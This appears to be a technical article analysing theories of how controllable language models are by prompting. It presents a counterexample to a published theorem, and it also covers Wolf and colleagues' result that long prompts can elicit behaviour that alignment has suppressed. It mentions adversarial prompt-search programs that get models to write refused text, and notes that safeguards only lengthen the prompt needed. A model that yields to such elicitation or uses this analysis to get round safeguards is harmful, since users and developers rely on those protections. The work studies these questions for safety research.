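The definition of a well-trained model limits how probable gibberish can be, but it doesn't require the model to be able to produce varied text. For example, a model could answer every prompt with "Hello." with probability 0.999 and spread the remaining probability thinly over all other texts. With θ = 0.5, this model counts as well-trained because its only probable sentence is meaningful, yet no user could get it to produce anything else with near certainty.

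Soatto and colleagues also describe a well-trained model, in words, as one that generates all meaningful sentences with high probability. The counting limit rules this out. With 10,000 possible starting tokens and a θ of one in a million, at most ten billion sentences can reach that probability, whereas the set of meaningful sentences is supposed to be infinite. Each sentence can still have a positive probability, but these probabilities have no positive lower bound, so no positive θ is low enough to include them all.

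A single θ does exist for meanings. Soatto and colleagues consider only finitely many classes, and under ordinary sampling each class has a positive probability after any given prompt. The smallest of these probabilities is therefore positive, so the first conclusion is correct for meanings. It is weak, though, because θ may be extremely small and the conclusion also holds for an untrained model.

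### The postulate

Near-certain control depends on Postulate 1. Soatto and colleagues reason that the map from starting texts to sentences can't be one-to-one over long runs, because many different starting texts can lead to the same sentence once the prompt has left the window. They suppose that within about one window's length, every sentence the model generates has at least one input that leads to it, and all inputs that lead to the same sentence have the same meaning. The map is "effectively" a bijection in the sense that a prompt engineer can invert it with high probability.

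A bijection requires every meaning to have some input that leads to it. If that input leads there with high probability, this requirement is very close to the definition of controllability for a user who may choose any prompt, so the argument assumes most of its conclusion.

The other half, that inputs with different meanings lead to different meanings, is false for any ordinary notion of meaning. "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" both lead to "Four." Declaring the two questions equivalent would save the postulate, but no human annotator would agree that they are. Control doesn't need this half, because a user who has one working prompt loses nothing if there is a second. But its failure affects the first half. When a map from a finite set to itself sends two members to the same place, it must miss another member. So if the meaning of a prompt fixed the meaning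 of the reply, any two prompts with different meanings but the same reply would leave some meaning that no prompt produces.

A map between meanings also exists only if prompts with the same meaning get replies with the same meaning. Recent measurements suggest that they often do, but not always. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with human survey respondents. When questions about values were paraphrased, people agreed with their own earlier answers about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and eight other models 100%. Reversing the order of the answer options doesn't change a question's meaning, but in another test it moved the share of Mistral's answers in one category by about 10.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for people.

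*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are easy for people and requires a model to answer correctly on repeated runs and on close variants of each task. Models from several providers fail some of these tasks. These failures are weaker evidence about the postulate, since a model can fail a task in the same way every time, and close variants of a task may differ in meaning.

Even if Postulate 1 were true, it might not help the user much. A chatbot that only rephrases its prompt satisfies the postulate, since every meaning leads to itself, but the user has to type a meaning in to get it out.

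Soatto and colleagues call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis". They state it as a postulate because testing it directly would require searching an exponentially large space, but they regard it as falsifiable in principle.

### What the experiments measured

In the same paper, Soatto and colleagues tested whether a language model can serve as the classifier φ. They used six datasets in which people had compared pairs of replies: the Helpful and Harmless collections from the AI company Anthropic, WebGPT Comparisons, and three collections of answers from Internet forums. The model saw two worked examples, one with each label, and then had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which reply people had preferred. For the models in the table below, the researchers repeated the test with 20 random choices of examples. The lower reference point was the accuracy of always giving the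 same answer, and the upper one was the accuracy of a reward model, which developers train on many thousands of human comparisons to score replies.

| Dataset | Same answer every time | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50.3% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 71.4% |
| Harmless | 51.7% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| WebGPT | 57.3% | 63.1% | 68.9% | 76.7% |
| Physics forum | 53.5% | 57.5% | 61.4% | 78.1% |
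| Engineering forum | 53.0% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
| "Explain like I'm five" forum | 53.8% | 57.0% | 59.1% | 71.5% |

LLaMA-7B was trained only to predict text, and Alpaca-7B is the same model with further training on instructions. Averaged over the six datasets, LLaMA-7B scored 57.6% and Alpaca-7B 59.6%, compared with 53.3% for a constant answer and 73.0% for the reward models, and on Helpful LLaMA-7B did better than Alpaca-7B. The contrast between the two models is much smaller than Soatto and colleagues suggest when they conclude that purely pre-trained models can't capture meanings and fine-tuned ones can. The larger GPT-3 beat the reward model on WebGPT, with 78.6%, but scored 51.1% on "Explain like I'm five", below a constant answer.

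The examples chosen for the prompt had a large effect, and some gave results worse than chance. If a prompted model is the classifier, changing the examples therefore changes the meanings. The human judgments behind the classes were also far from unanimous. On four forum datasets, the votes on a pair had an average entropy of 0.77 to 0.85 bits, where an even split gives 1 bit and a three-to-one vote gives 0.81.

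None of these experiments tests controllability, because a model could judge every pair of replies correctly and still refuse to write many of them. A test of controllability would fix a target meaning, search for a prompt that produces it, and measure how often the model's replies express that meaning.

### Excluding gibberish

Bhargava and colleagues' objection to considering only meaningful sentences applies to prompts as well as targets. They point out that Soatto and colleagues concede that a well-trained bot's reachable set is unpredictable if someone feeds it gibberish. People do this with automatic prompt-search programs, which swap tokens one at a time to make a chosen output more probable, without requiring the prompt to be readable. Attackers have used these programs to make models produce text that the models' developers trained them to refuse.

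The objection matters for proofs of safety but not for proofs of controllability. If meaningful prompts are enough to reach a target, allowing gibberish as well can't make it unreachable, so a proof of controllability can leave gibberish prompts out. A proof of safety has to include them, because even if no meaningful prompt leads to toxic text, an attacker with a search program could find a gibberish prompt that does. Soatto and colleagues recommend safeguards at both the input and the output, partly because arbitrary inputs might in theory let an adversary extract the model's weights.

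Restricting the targets is easier to defend, because almost all token sequences are gibberish. If the definition included them, a chatbot would count as uncontrollable just because it couldn't write random strings. Bhargava and colleagues also can't test every sequence, so they measure controllability on a dataset of chosen starting texts and targets.

### Choosing the classes

Whether a model is controllable over meanings depends on how finely the classifier divides them. Every model is controllable if all replies belong to one class, because any reply hits the target, while giving each sentence its own class brings back the problem of reaching an exact text. Merging two classes never makes a target harder to reach, since the probability of the merged class is the sum of theirs. Control over a fine classification therefore implies control over every coarser one, but the reverse isn't always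 true. In their discussion of safeguards, Soatto and colleagues use only two classes, "toxic" and "tame", and an adversary needs just one prompt that reliably produces something toxic.

Cheng and colleagues think that earlier control theory for language models often relies on impractical assumptions. They make the classification of outputs an explicit part of the system they study, and warn that guarantees obtained with one classification do not transfer to another. When a fine classification would need too many samples, they suggest dividing the outputs into just "safe" and "unsafe".

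Soatto and several colleagues later tried to derive meanings from the model itself. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) defines the meaning of a text as the distribution of its possible continuations. To compare two texts, the method samples continuations of both, computes how probable each continuation is after either text, and averages the difference in log-probability per token. Ten to twenty continuations per text are enough for a good estimate, and the method also works for unfinished sentences. It gives a degree of similarity, so a definite target still requires a cutoff.

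*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version, in which two texts have the same meaning if the model's output after them is identical. An alternative version requires the same distribution of continuations. Prompts with the same meaning then get the same distribution of replies, which removes one difficulty with Postulate 1. But ordinary paraphrases are unlikely to give exactly the same probabilities for every continuation, so the forty ways of saying "We close at six" could count as forty meanings, and the gain from grouping would disappear.

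Research on detecting wrong answers has produced classes that are easier to use. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second, strong language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". Each reply then belongs to exactly one class, and sampling many replies to a prompt gives an estimate of each class's probability. They use these estimates to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the same estimates would show whether a prompt reaches a meaning at level θ.

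Another common method compares replies in pairs. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) put two replies in the same class if a language model judges that each implies the other. As *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out, pairwise judgments yield separate classes only if they form an equivalence relation. Among other things, this means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A tolerant judge can violate this by matching "six" with "ten past six" and "ten past six" with "twenty past six", but not "six" with "twenty past six".

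McCabe and colleagues also estimate how many meanings a single prompt can produce, including those that a small sample misses. One of the formulas they build on comes from the study of unseen animal species. If $n$ replies show $k$ meanings, and $f_1$ of these appear only once, the estimated total is

$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If ten replies contain four meanings, two of which appear only once each, the estimated total is five meanings. Such estimates cover the meanings that a prompt can produce with positive probability. A meaning that the prompt reaches with near certainty would appear in nearly every reply.

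The judge's errors can distort a measurement of control in either direction. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common judges on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which scores overall similarity, gave contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact an average score of 0.91 out of 1. A classifier based on it might accept "Madrid" when the target is "Paris" and make control look easier than it is. Models that judge implication gave 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content. These models would split one meaning into several and make control look harder. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that takes the question as input along with each answer. Using it in existing methods for detecting unreliable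 answers improved them in 120 of 126 comparisons.

Even an accurate judge needs a rule about which differences matter. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore expressions of confidence when grouping answers, so "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" belong together. That is sensible for scoring quiz answers, but this grouping can't be used to measure whether a prompt makes a chatbot admit doubt.

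## When a user can control a chatbot's latest tokens

Besides Postulate 1, Soatto and colleagues support their claim about chatbots with two theorems about exact tokens rather than meanings. The theorems give conditions under which a user can make the latest tokens in the context window match any chosen sequence. Theorem 1, which is correct, gives a condition that every controllable chatbot meets. Theorem 2 gives a condition meant to guarantee control, but it is false for targets of three or more tokens. A chatbot with a two-token vocabulary provides a counterexample that readers can check by hand.

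### One token each

In the model, the bot and the user take turns, and each writes one token per round. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_C)$ be the window before round $k$, with the oldest token first, and let $f(x)$ be the token the bot writes when it sees $x$. The bot writes first and the user then types $u$, so two tokens enter the window and the two oldest drop out:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_{i+2}(k) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, C-2$$

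$$x_{C-1}(k+1) = f(x(k)), \qquad x_C(k+1) = u(k)$$

The paper's main text has $x_{i+1}(k)$ in the first equation, which would move each token by only one place. This must be a misprint, because nothing would then copy the user's token out of the last place, and it would be lost after one round. The proofs in the appendix use the shift by two.

After a few rounds, the user's tokens occupy positions $C$, $C-2$, $C-4$ and so on, with the bot's tokens between them. The last $\ell$ tokens are controllable if, for any starting window and any target, some finite sequence of user tokens makes them equal to the target (Definition 6). The definition doesn't restrict the older tokens.

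Controlling the last token alone is trivial, since the user types it. With $\ell = 4$, the target is a bot token, a user token, a second bot token and a second user token. The user has to get the bot to write its two tokens at the right moments. The target also fixes what the user types between them, so the user can't choose that token to influence the bot's second one. Most of the influence has to come from tokens typed earlier.

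People and chatbots normally exchange whole messages. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat each exchange as one step and conclude that analyzing conversations this way calls for data-driven methods instead of formulas. The one-token model is less realistic, but its equations are exact enough to support proofs.

### A condition that controllable bots must meet

Theorem 1 concerns the bot's next token as a function of the older part of the window. Hold the latest $\ell - 2$ tokens fixed and call them $r$. If the last $\ell$ tokens are controllable, then for every $r$ and every token $y$ there are older tokens $o$ that make the bot write $y$:

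$$\forall\, r \in \mathcal{A}^{\ell-2} \;\; \forall\, y \in \mathcal{A} \;\; \exists\, o \in \mathcal{A}^{C-\ell+2}: \quad f(o, r) = y$$

In mathematical terms, the next-token function is onto (surjective) in the older tokens for every choice of the recent ones.

The proof uses the last round needed to reach a target. For any $r$ and $y$, let the target be $r$, then $y$, then any user token. If the starting window doesn't match this target, the user needs at least one round to reach it. The last round moved $r$ two places and added $y$ and the user's token, so just before that round the window ended in $r$, and the bot responded with $y$. The older tokens in that window are the $o$ that the theorem requires.

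The condition gets harder to meet as $\ell$ grows. For $\ell = 2$, there are no recent tokens to hold fixed, and the bot only has to be able to write each token in its vocabulary after some window. For $\ell = 20$ and a window of 1,000 tokens, the latest 18 are fixed, and the other 982 leave plenty of room for an instruction about what to write next. For control of the entire window, $\ell = 1{,}000$, and only the two oldest tokens can be changed. If the other 998 list the even numbers in order, changing the two tokens before the list would have to be enough to make the bot continue with any token in its vocabulary. A real model is very unlikely to behave like this, so a user almost certainly can't control a full window in the sense of Definition 6.

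The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It guarantees that a suitable window exists, but not that the user can bring that window about.

### A condition meant to guarantee control

Theorem 2 states that the last $\ell$ tokens are controllable if, for any fixed values of the other tokens in the window, the bot's next token is a bijective function of the oldest user token among the last $\ell$. This user token is in place $C-\ell+2$ if $\ell$ is even and $C-\ell+1$ if $\ell$ is odd. Bijective means that each possible token in that place produces a different next token, and every next token can be produced.

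Real chatbots don't come close to meeting this hypothesis. When the text ends with "two plus two equals", replacing one word a few lines earlier usually leaves the next token unchanged, but the hypothesis requires every replacement to change it. Postulate 1 wouldn't imply the hypothesis, because it relates the meanings of whole sentences and implies nothing about the effect of one token with the rest held fixed. A chatbot that doesn't meet the hypothesis might still be controllable, since Theorem 2 is meant to give only a sufficient condition.

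Soatto and colleagues write out the proof for $C = 6$ and $\ell = 4$, where the special place is the fourth. They use feedback linearization, a technique from nonlinear control that looks for new variables in which a complicated system becomes a simple chain. With $F(x,u)$ for the window after one round, the new variables are

$$(z_1, \dots, z_6) = \big(x_1,\; x_2,\; x_3,\; x_5,\; f(x),\; f(F(x,u))\big)$$

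The last four of these are successive bot tokens. The bot's two latest are $x_3$ and $x_5$, its next is $f(x)$, and the one after that is $f(F(x,u))$. The list omits the user's tokens $x_4$ and $x_6$, but the proof is meant to recover them from their effect on the bot's next two tokens.

The argument has four steps:

1. The change of variables can be undone, so every $z$ corresponds to exactly one $x$.
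2. In the new variables, each round passes values along a chain. $z_3$ takes the value of $z_4$, $z_4$ that of $z_5$, and $z_5$ that of $z_6$, while $z_6$ takes a new value $v$, the next bot token in line.
3. By choosing $u$, the user can give $v$ any value.
4. The user can therefore fill the chain with any four values in four rounds, and undoing the change of variables gives control of $x_3$ to $x_6$.

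Steps 2 and 3 would put the system in controller form, which is always reachable.

### A bot that the user can control

Let the vocabulary consist of 0 and 1, and let all sums be modulo 2, so that $1 + 1 = 0$. Consider the bot

$$f(x) = x_4 + x_6 \pmod 2$$

With the other tokens fixed, changing $x_4$ always changes the bot's next token, so this bot meets the hypothesis of Theorem 2 for $\ell = 4$. Suppose the window starts with six zeros and the user wants it to end in 1, 0, 0, 1. The user types 1, 0, 0, 1:

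| Round | Window before | Bot writes | User types | Window after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 0 1 0 0 1 |

The user's tokens equal the target here only by coincidence. For a general target $(t_3, t_4, t_5, t_6)$, the user types $t_3 + t_4 + t_5$, then $t_4 + t_5$, then $t_4$, then $t_6$. These four tokens work from every starting window, because after two rounds this bot's replies depend only on what the user has typed since the start.

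### A bot that the user cannot control

Now add one term:

$$f(x) = x_4 + x_5 + x_6 \pmod 2$$

Changing $x_4$ alone still always changes the bot's next token, so the hypothesis of Theorem 2 still holds. In the next window, the fourth place holds the old $x_6$ and the fifth holds $x_4 + x_5 + x_6$. Their sum is

$$x_6 + (x_4 + x_5 + x_6) = x_4 + x_5 \pmod 2$$

because the two copies of $x_6$ cancel. The quantity $x_4 + x_5$ therefore never changes, whatever the user types. From all zeros it stays at 0, so $x_4$ and $x_5$ are always equal, and no window in which they differ is reachable. For example, the user can never make the last four tokens 0, 0, 1, 0. Only 8 of the 16 possible targets are reachable from all zeros, and Theorem 2 is false as stated for $\ell = 4$.

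The fourth place holds what the user typed in the previous round, and the fifth holds the bot's response. If the conversation starts from all zeros, the bot therefore repeats the user's latest token every time. If it starts with $x_4$ and $x_5$ different, the bot contradicts the user every time, and nothing the user types can switch it from one behaviour to the other.

The same bot is a counterexample to Theorem 2 for $\ell = 3$. The special place is again the fourth, and the last three tokens include $x_4$ and $x_5$. For $\ell = 5$ or 6, the special place is the second, and the bot $x_2 + x_3 + x_6$ also repeats the user forever when started from all zeros. The same construction works for longer windows and targets, so the theorem fails for every $\ell \geq 3$. It also fails for larger vocabularies. With tokens numbered from 0 to $V-1$, the bot $x_6 + x_5 - x_4$, taken modulo $V$, is bijective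 in $x_4$ and repeats the user's token when started from all zeros.

A computer can confirm the six-token examples by brute force. Engineers call such a system, with binary states and inputs, a Boolean control network, and *Reference Output Tracking in Boolean Control Networks* (2026) gives the standard test. There are 64 possible windows, so the test uses a 64-by-64 matrix, with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if some user token takes window $i$ to window $j$ in one round, and 0 otherwise. Window $j$ is reachable from window $i$ in $k$ rounds if and only if the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ of the matrix's $k$-th power is positive. For the bot $x_4 + x_5 + x_6$, the column for the all-zero window has 16 positive entries in the fourth power and every later one, all in rows for windows with $x_4 = x_5$. *Data-based control of Logical Networks* (2025) points out that the same representation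 covers any finite sets of states and inputs. The test therefore works for larger vocabularies in principle, but it is impractical for windows of realistic size.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The error that the counterexample exposes is in step 3. Write $a$ for $f(x)$, $u$ for the token the user types now and $u'$ for the one typed in the next round. The value that enters the end of the chain is

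$$v = f\big(x_5,\; x_6,\; a,\; u,\; b(u),\; u'\big), \qquad b(u) = f(x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6, a, u)$$

The user's token $u$ is in the fourth place, and the proof concludes from the hypothesis that some choice of $u$ gives $v$ any desired value. But the hypothesis applies only when the other five places are held fixed. The fifth place holds $b(u)$, the bot's response to $u$, which can change when $u$ does. For the bot $x_4 + x_5 + x_6$, the response is $b(u) = x_6 + a + u$, so

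$$v = u + (x_6 + a + u) + u' = x_6 + a + u' \pmod 2$$

and $u$ cancels out. The direct effect of the user's token and its indirect effect through the bot's response are equal and opposite.

Step 1 has a similar flaw. To recover $x_4$ and $x_6$, the proof solves one equation for each, but both unknowns can appear in both equations. For example, the bot $x_2 + x_4 + x_6$ also meets the hypothesis, but the unknowns appear in its two equations only as the sum $x_4 + x_6$, so the equations can't determine the two tokens separately. The proof's conclusion still holds for this bot, which is controllable for $\ell = 4$, although the user needs five rounds instead of four.

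The theorem is correct for $\ell = 2$, and its proof takes two lines. In this case the special place is the last one, which holds the token the user has just typed. The user first types a token that makes the bot respond with the desired bot token, then types the desired user token. No earlier bot response can interfere, because the bot writes its first-round token before the user types anything.

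No correction appears to have been published. As of February 2026, the public record for Soatto and colleagues' paper showed only one version, dated 29 May 2023, and no erratum. Liu and colleagues, who include all four of the original researchers, cited it in 2024 as the first analysis of controllability and did not mention a problem. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) credits it with proving that language models are controllable in the space of meanings under idealized assumptions. Cheng and colleagues raise a different objection, that the assumptions are impractical. The problem here is that the two-token bot meets Theorem 2's assumption and the conclusion is still false.

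### Attentive bots

Soatto and colleagues introduce one more condition, which might seem to exclude bots like these. They call a model attentive to a token $x_i$ if

$$\frac{\partial f(x_1, \dots, x_C)}{\partial x_i} > 0$$

and τ-attentive if the derivative is greater than some $\tau > 0$. An attentive bot is one that doesn't ignore any of the user's tokens. They don't expect training on Internet text alone to produce this property, and they see instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, as a way of producing it.

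The condition makes literal sense only if tokens are real numbers. Actual tokens are items on a list, so one can't differentiate with respect to them. One can differentiate the model's scores with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens, but the result is a matrix, and the paper doesn't explain what it means for a matrix to be greater than zero. A user can also change the scores without changing the text. If the top token's logit is 5 and a change in the user's wording raises the runner-up's from 1 to 2, a chatbot that uses greedy decoding still writes the same token.

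With tokens as real numbers, the condition has a clear connection to Theorem 2. A function whose derivative is always positive never takes the same value twice, and if the derivative always exceeds a fixed $\tau$, the function takes every real value. A τ-attentive bot would therefore meet the theorem's hypothesis. But it could still be uncontrollable. Take a window of four real numbers and the bot

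$$f(x) = x_2 - x_3 + x_4$$

The user's tokens are $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the derivative with respect to each is 1. In the next window, the second place minus the third is $x_4 - (x_2 - x_3 + x_4) = -(x_2 - x_3)$. The difference between the two places changes sign every round but keeps the same size, so if the window starts as all zeros, they stay equal. The bot responds to everything the user types, but the user still can't control it, because its response to its own earlier token cancels part of the user's influence.

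### A condition that works

The argument can be repaired by considering the bot's tokens together. For $\ell = 4$, suppose the user spends two rounds on preparation, typing $v_1$ and $v_2$, and then two rounds on the target, typing the prescribed tokens $p_1$ and $p_2$. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the tokens the bot writes in the last two rounds. The first depends on the starting window, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the second depends on $p_1$ as well. The required condition is

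$$\text{for every starting window and every } p_1, \quad (v_1, v_2) \mapsto (b_1, b_2) \text{ is onto } \mathcal{A}^2$$

If this holds, the user can choose preparatory tokens that produce any desired pair of bot tokens, and types the other two target tokens directly. The last four tokens are then controllable in four rounds. The two binary bots differ in exactly this respect. From all zeros, with $p_1 = 0$, they respond as follows:

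| User prepares with $v_1, v_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ for the bot $x_4 + x_6$ | $b_1, b_2$ for the bot $x_4 + x_5 + x_6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first bot produces all four pairs, and the second produces only two.

For longer targets, the condition must hold for all the target's bot tokens jointly, whatever user tokens the target prescribes before its last bot token. The user may also need more preparatory rounds than the target has bot tokens. For example, the bot $x_2 + x_4 + x_6$ needs three rounds for a target with two bot tokens. For a fixed number of rounds, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, so it nearly restates controllability. It is useful because it shows that a proof must do more than establish that each user token influences some later bot token when everything else is held fixed.

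Theorem 2 also holds under a simpler extra assumption, that the bot ignores every token newer than the special place. The user's token then can't act through the bot's intermediate responses, so each preparatory token determines one bot token in the target, and the user can choose the preparatory tokens one after another. But real chatbots respond to the user's latest words, so a bot that ignores them is not a useful model.

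Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove a related result for continuous inputs. They consider a transformer that controls a robot, receiving observations and producing actions in alternation, with each new action based on all earlier observations and actions. For almost all settings of the weights, almost every sequence of actions is the response to some sequence of observations. This is a joint condition like the one above, since it covers the whole sequence of outputs together. ("Almost" here excludes only sets of volume zero.)

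The result doesn't settle the chatbot question, for two reasons. First, its observations are vectors that can take any value, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results about language models assume direct control over the input vectors. A user who types tokens doesn't have that control. Second, its target is easier to reach because it includes only the actions, whereas Definition 6 also prescribes the user's tokens. If the user's tokens aren't prescribed, a user can make even the bot $x_4 + x_5 + x_6$ write any sequence of tokens. Starting from all zeros, the user types each token just before the bot is to write it.

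### From a fixed response to a random one

Both theorems treat the bot's token as a fixed function of the window, so they apply directly only to greedy decoding. Even a correct version of Theorem 2 would therefore not establish almost-certain reachability for a bot that samples its tokens. Soatto and colleagues include sampling noise in their earlier equations, but they leave it out of the turn-taking model and return to it only when they discuss safeguards.

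The missing step is a bound on the chance that the conversation goes as planned. Suppose the user has a plan of $R$ rounds that works under greedy decoding. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the sampled token in round $j$ equals the greedy one, given that all earlier ones did. The plan then succeeds with probability at least

$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R$$

For a four-round plan, the product of the $q_j$ is 0.96 if every $q_j$ is 0.99, 0.66 if every $q_j$ is 0.9, and 0.13 if every $q_j$ is 0.6. To guarantee a success probability of 0.95 this way, the user needs the four $q_j$ to have a geometric mean of at least about 0.987.

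Some deviations do no harm. The output of the bot $x_4 + x_6$ does not depend on its own earlier tokens, so a wrong token in the first two rounds has no effect on later ones and has moved out of the last four places by the time the plan ends. Only the last two rounds matter, so with $q_j = 0.9$ the user succeeds with probability 0.81 instead of 0.66. In a transformer, the bot's earlier tokens normally do influence what follows.

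If an attempt fails, a user who has time can retry without first restoring the original context. Controllability under greedy decoding means there is a plan from every window, including the one the failed attempt left. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.66, the chance of success within three attempts (12 rounds) is 96%.

When the target has to be in place after a fixed number of rounds, Theorem 1 has a probabilistic counterpart. If the user can achieve every target from every window with probability at least θ, then for any latest $\ell - 2$ tokens $r$ and any token $y$, some older tokens $o$ satisfy

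$$P(y \mid o, r) \geq \theta$$

The bot samples its final token after a window that ends in $r$. If $y$ had a probability below θ after every such window, no mixture of these windows could raise it to θ. Only one token can have a probability above one half after a given window. For each recent text, near-certain control with a 10,000-token vocabulary therefore requires at least 10,000 older texts, each of which makes a different next token almost certain. The theorems don't show that such texts exist for a real model, but automatic prompt search can test particular cases.

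## How prompts raise the probability of an output

To write a specific 100-token text with near certainty, a model has to give each token a probability of about 0.9995. One explanation of how a prompt could raise the probabilities this high treats the model as a mixture of text sources and the prompt as evidence about which source is producing the text. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used this idea to prove a theorem about unwanted behaviour, such as offensive replies, that training has made rare but not eliminated. The same mathematics applies to behaviour that people want.

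### A prompt as evidence

Suppose that the model's probability for any text $s$, before it has read a prompt, is a mixture of two distributions:

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

The component $P_-$ shows the behaviour in question, $P_+$ covers everything else, and $\alpha$ is the prior share of $P_-$. If the model then reads the prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives $P_-$ a new share $w$:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

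The left side is the log-odds of the component $P_-$. A prompt raises these log-odds if it is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. After the prompt, the model's next words come from $P_-$ with probability $w$.

Take a component with a prior share of one in a million, and suppose that each prompt token adds 0.5 to the log-odds. (With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.) The log-odds start at −13.8 and rise in a straight line, but the share follows an S-shaped curve:

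| Prompt tokens | Log-odds | Share of the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | −8.8 | 0.00015 |
| 20 | −3.8 | 0.022 |
| 28 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 37 | 4.7 | 0.991 |
| 46 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

An observer who looked only at the replies would see almost no effect for the first 20 tokens, but after 37 tokens the component's share is above 99%. Even with a much smaller prior of one in a trillion, the user would need only 65 tokens to pass 99%.

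The mixture also explains how a long text can become nearly certain. For any text $\mathbf{y}$,

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid s) \geq w\,P_-(\mathbf{y}\mid s)$$

so the doubt about which component is at work reduces the probability once, not once per token. If $w$ is 0.99 and the component is certain to write a particular 100-token text, the model writes it with probability at least 0.99, which is a geometric mean of 0.9999 per token. But the component itself has to be nearly certain of the text. A component that chooses evenly among a thousand wordings gives each of them a probability of only 0.001, however large its share becomes.

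### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score $B$ between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). Write $B_P(s)$ for the expected score of the next sentence that the distribution $P$ produces after the prompt $s$. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The model is a mixture of $P_-$ and $P_+$, as above, with $\alpha > 0$.
- $P_-$ behaves badly after every prompt: there is a number $\gamma$, with $-1 \leq \gamma < 0$, such that $B_{P_-}(s) \leq \gamma$ for all $s$.
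- $P_-$ is β-distinguishable from $P_+$, for some $\beta > 0$. This means that for every $n > 0$, if $s$ consists of $n$ sentences drawn from $P_-$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] > \beta$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P_-/P_+)$ over next sentences drawn from $P_-$. It measures how much evidence one more such sentence provides, on average, for $P_-$ over $P_+$. The assumption is that this amount does not shrink toward zero as the prompt gets longer.

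The theorem concludes that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt $s^*$ with $B_P(s^*) < \gamma + \varepsilon$, and that a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough.

The proof follows the Bayesian calculation. Draw $n$ sentences from $P_-$. The expected value of $\log(P_-(s)/P_+(s))$ is a sum of $n$ divergences, so it is greater than $\beta n$. At least one prompt does as well as the average, and for that prompt $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $e^{-\beta n}$. Wolf and colleagues also show that the expected score of the whole model differs from that of $P_-$ by at most

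$$2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

which is smaller than $\varepsilon$ once $n$ reaches the stated length. In the numerical example, sentences of 20 tokens would give $\beta = 10$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula then gives two sentences, or 40 tokens, close to the 37 found above.

Common safeguards increase the required prompt length, but a long enough prompt still works. If the operator samples $n$ replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt has to be longer by $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences, which is 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand replies and $\beta = 10$. A well-behaved system prompt counts as evidence for $P_+$ that the user's text has to outweigh, so the extra length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies also count as evidence for $P_+$, so a user needs more text in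 total over several small steps than in a single prompt. The results for system prompts and conversations require further assumptions, including a limit on how much the log-ratio varies, and they hold with high probability, not always.

A prompt can make the model behave as badly as the component but no worse, so how close this comes to almost-certain reachability depends on γ. If $\gamma = -1$, an expected score below $-1 + \varepsilon$ means that the next sentence has a negative score with probability greater than $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\gamma = -0.2$, the guaranteed probability is only $0.2 - \varepsilon$.

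### Where the assumptions can fail

A positive probability alone does not guarantee that a prompt can make a behaviour more likely, although Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as applying, within their framework, to any behaviour with a finite probability. For example, if a chatbot ignores its context and writes an offensive sentence with probability 0.01 each time, no prompt can raise that probability.

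This chatbot, which ignores its context, violates the assumptions because they concern the probabilities of whole texts, not single replies. If $P_-$ has share $\alpha$ and behaves badly after every prompt, the unprompted model must have a probability of at least about $\alpha$ of starting to behave badly and continuing to do so, on average, for as long as it writes. The probability that this chatbot writes a mostly offensive text shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so no fixed positive $\alpha$ satisfies the assumptions.

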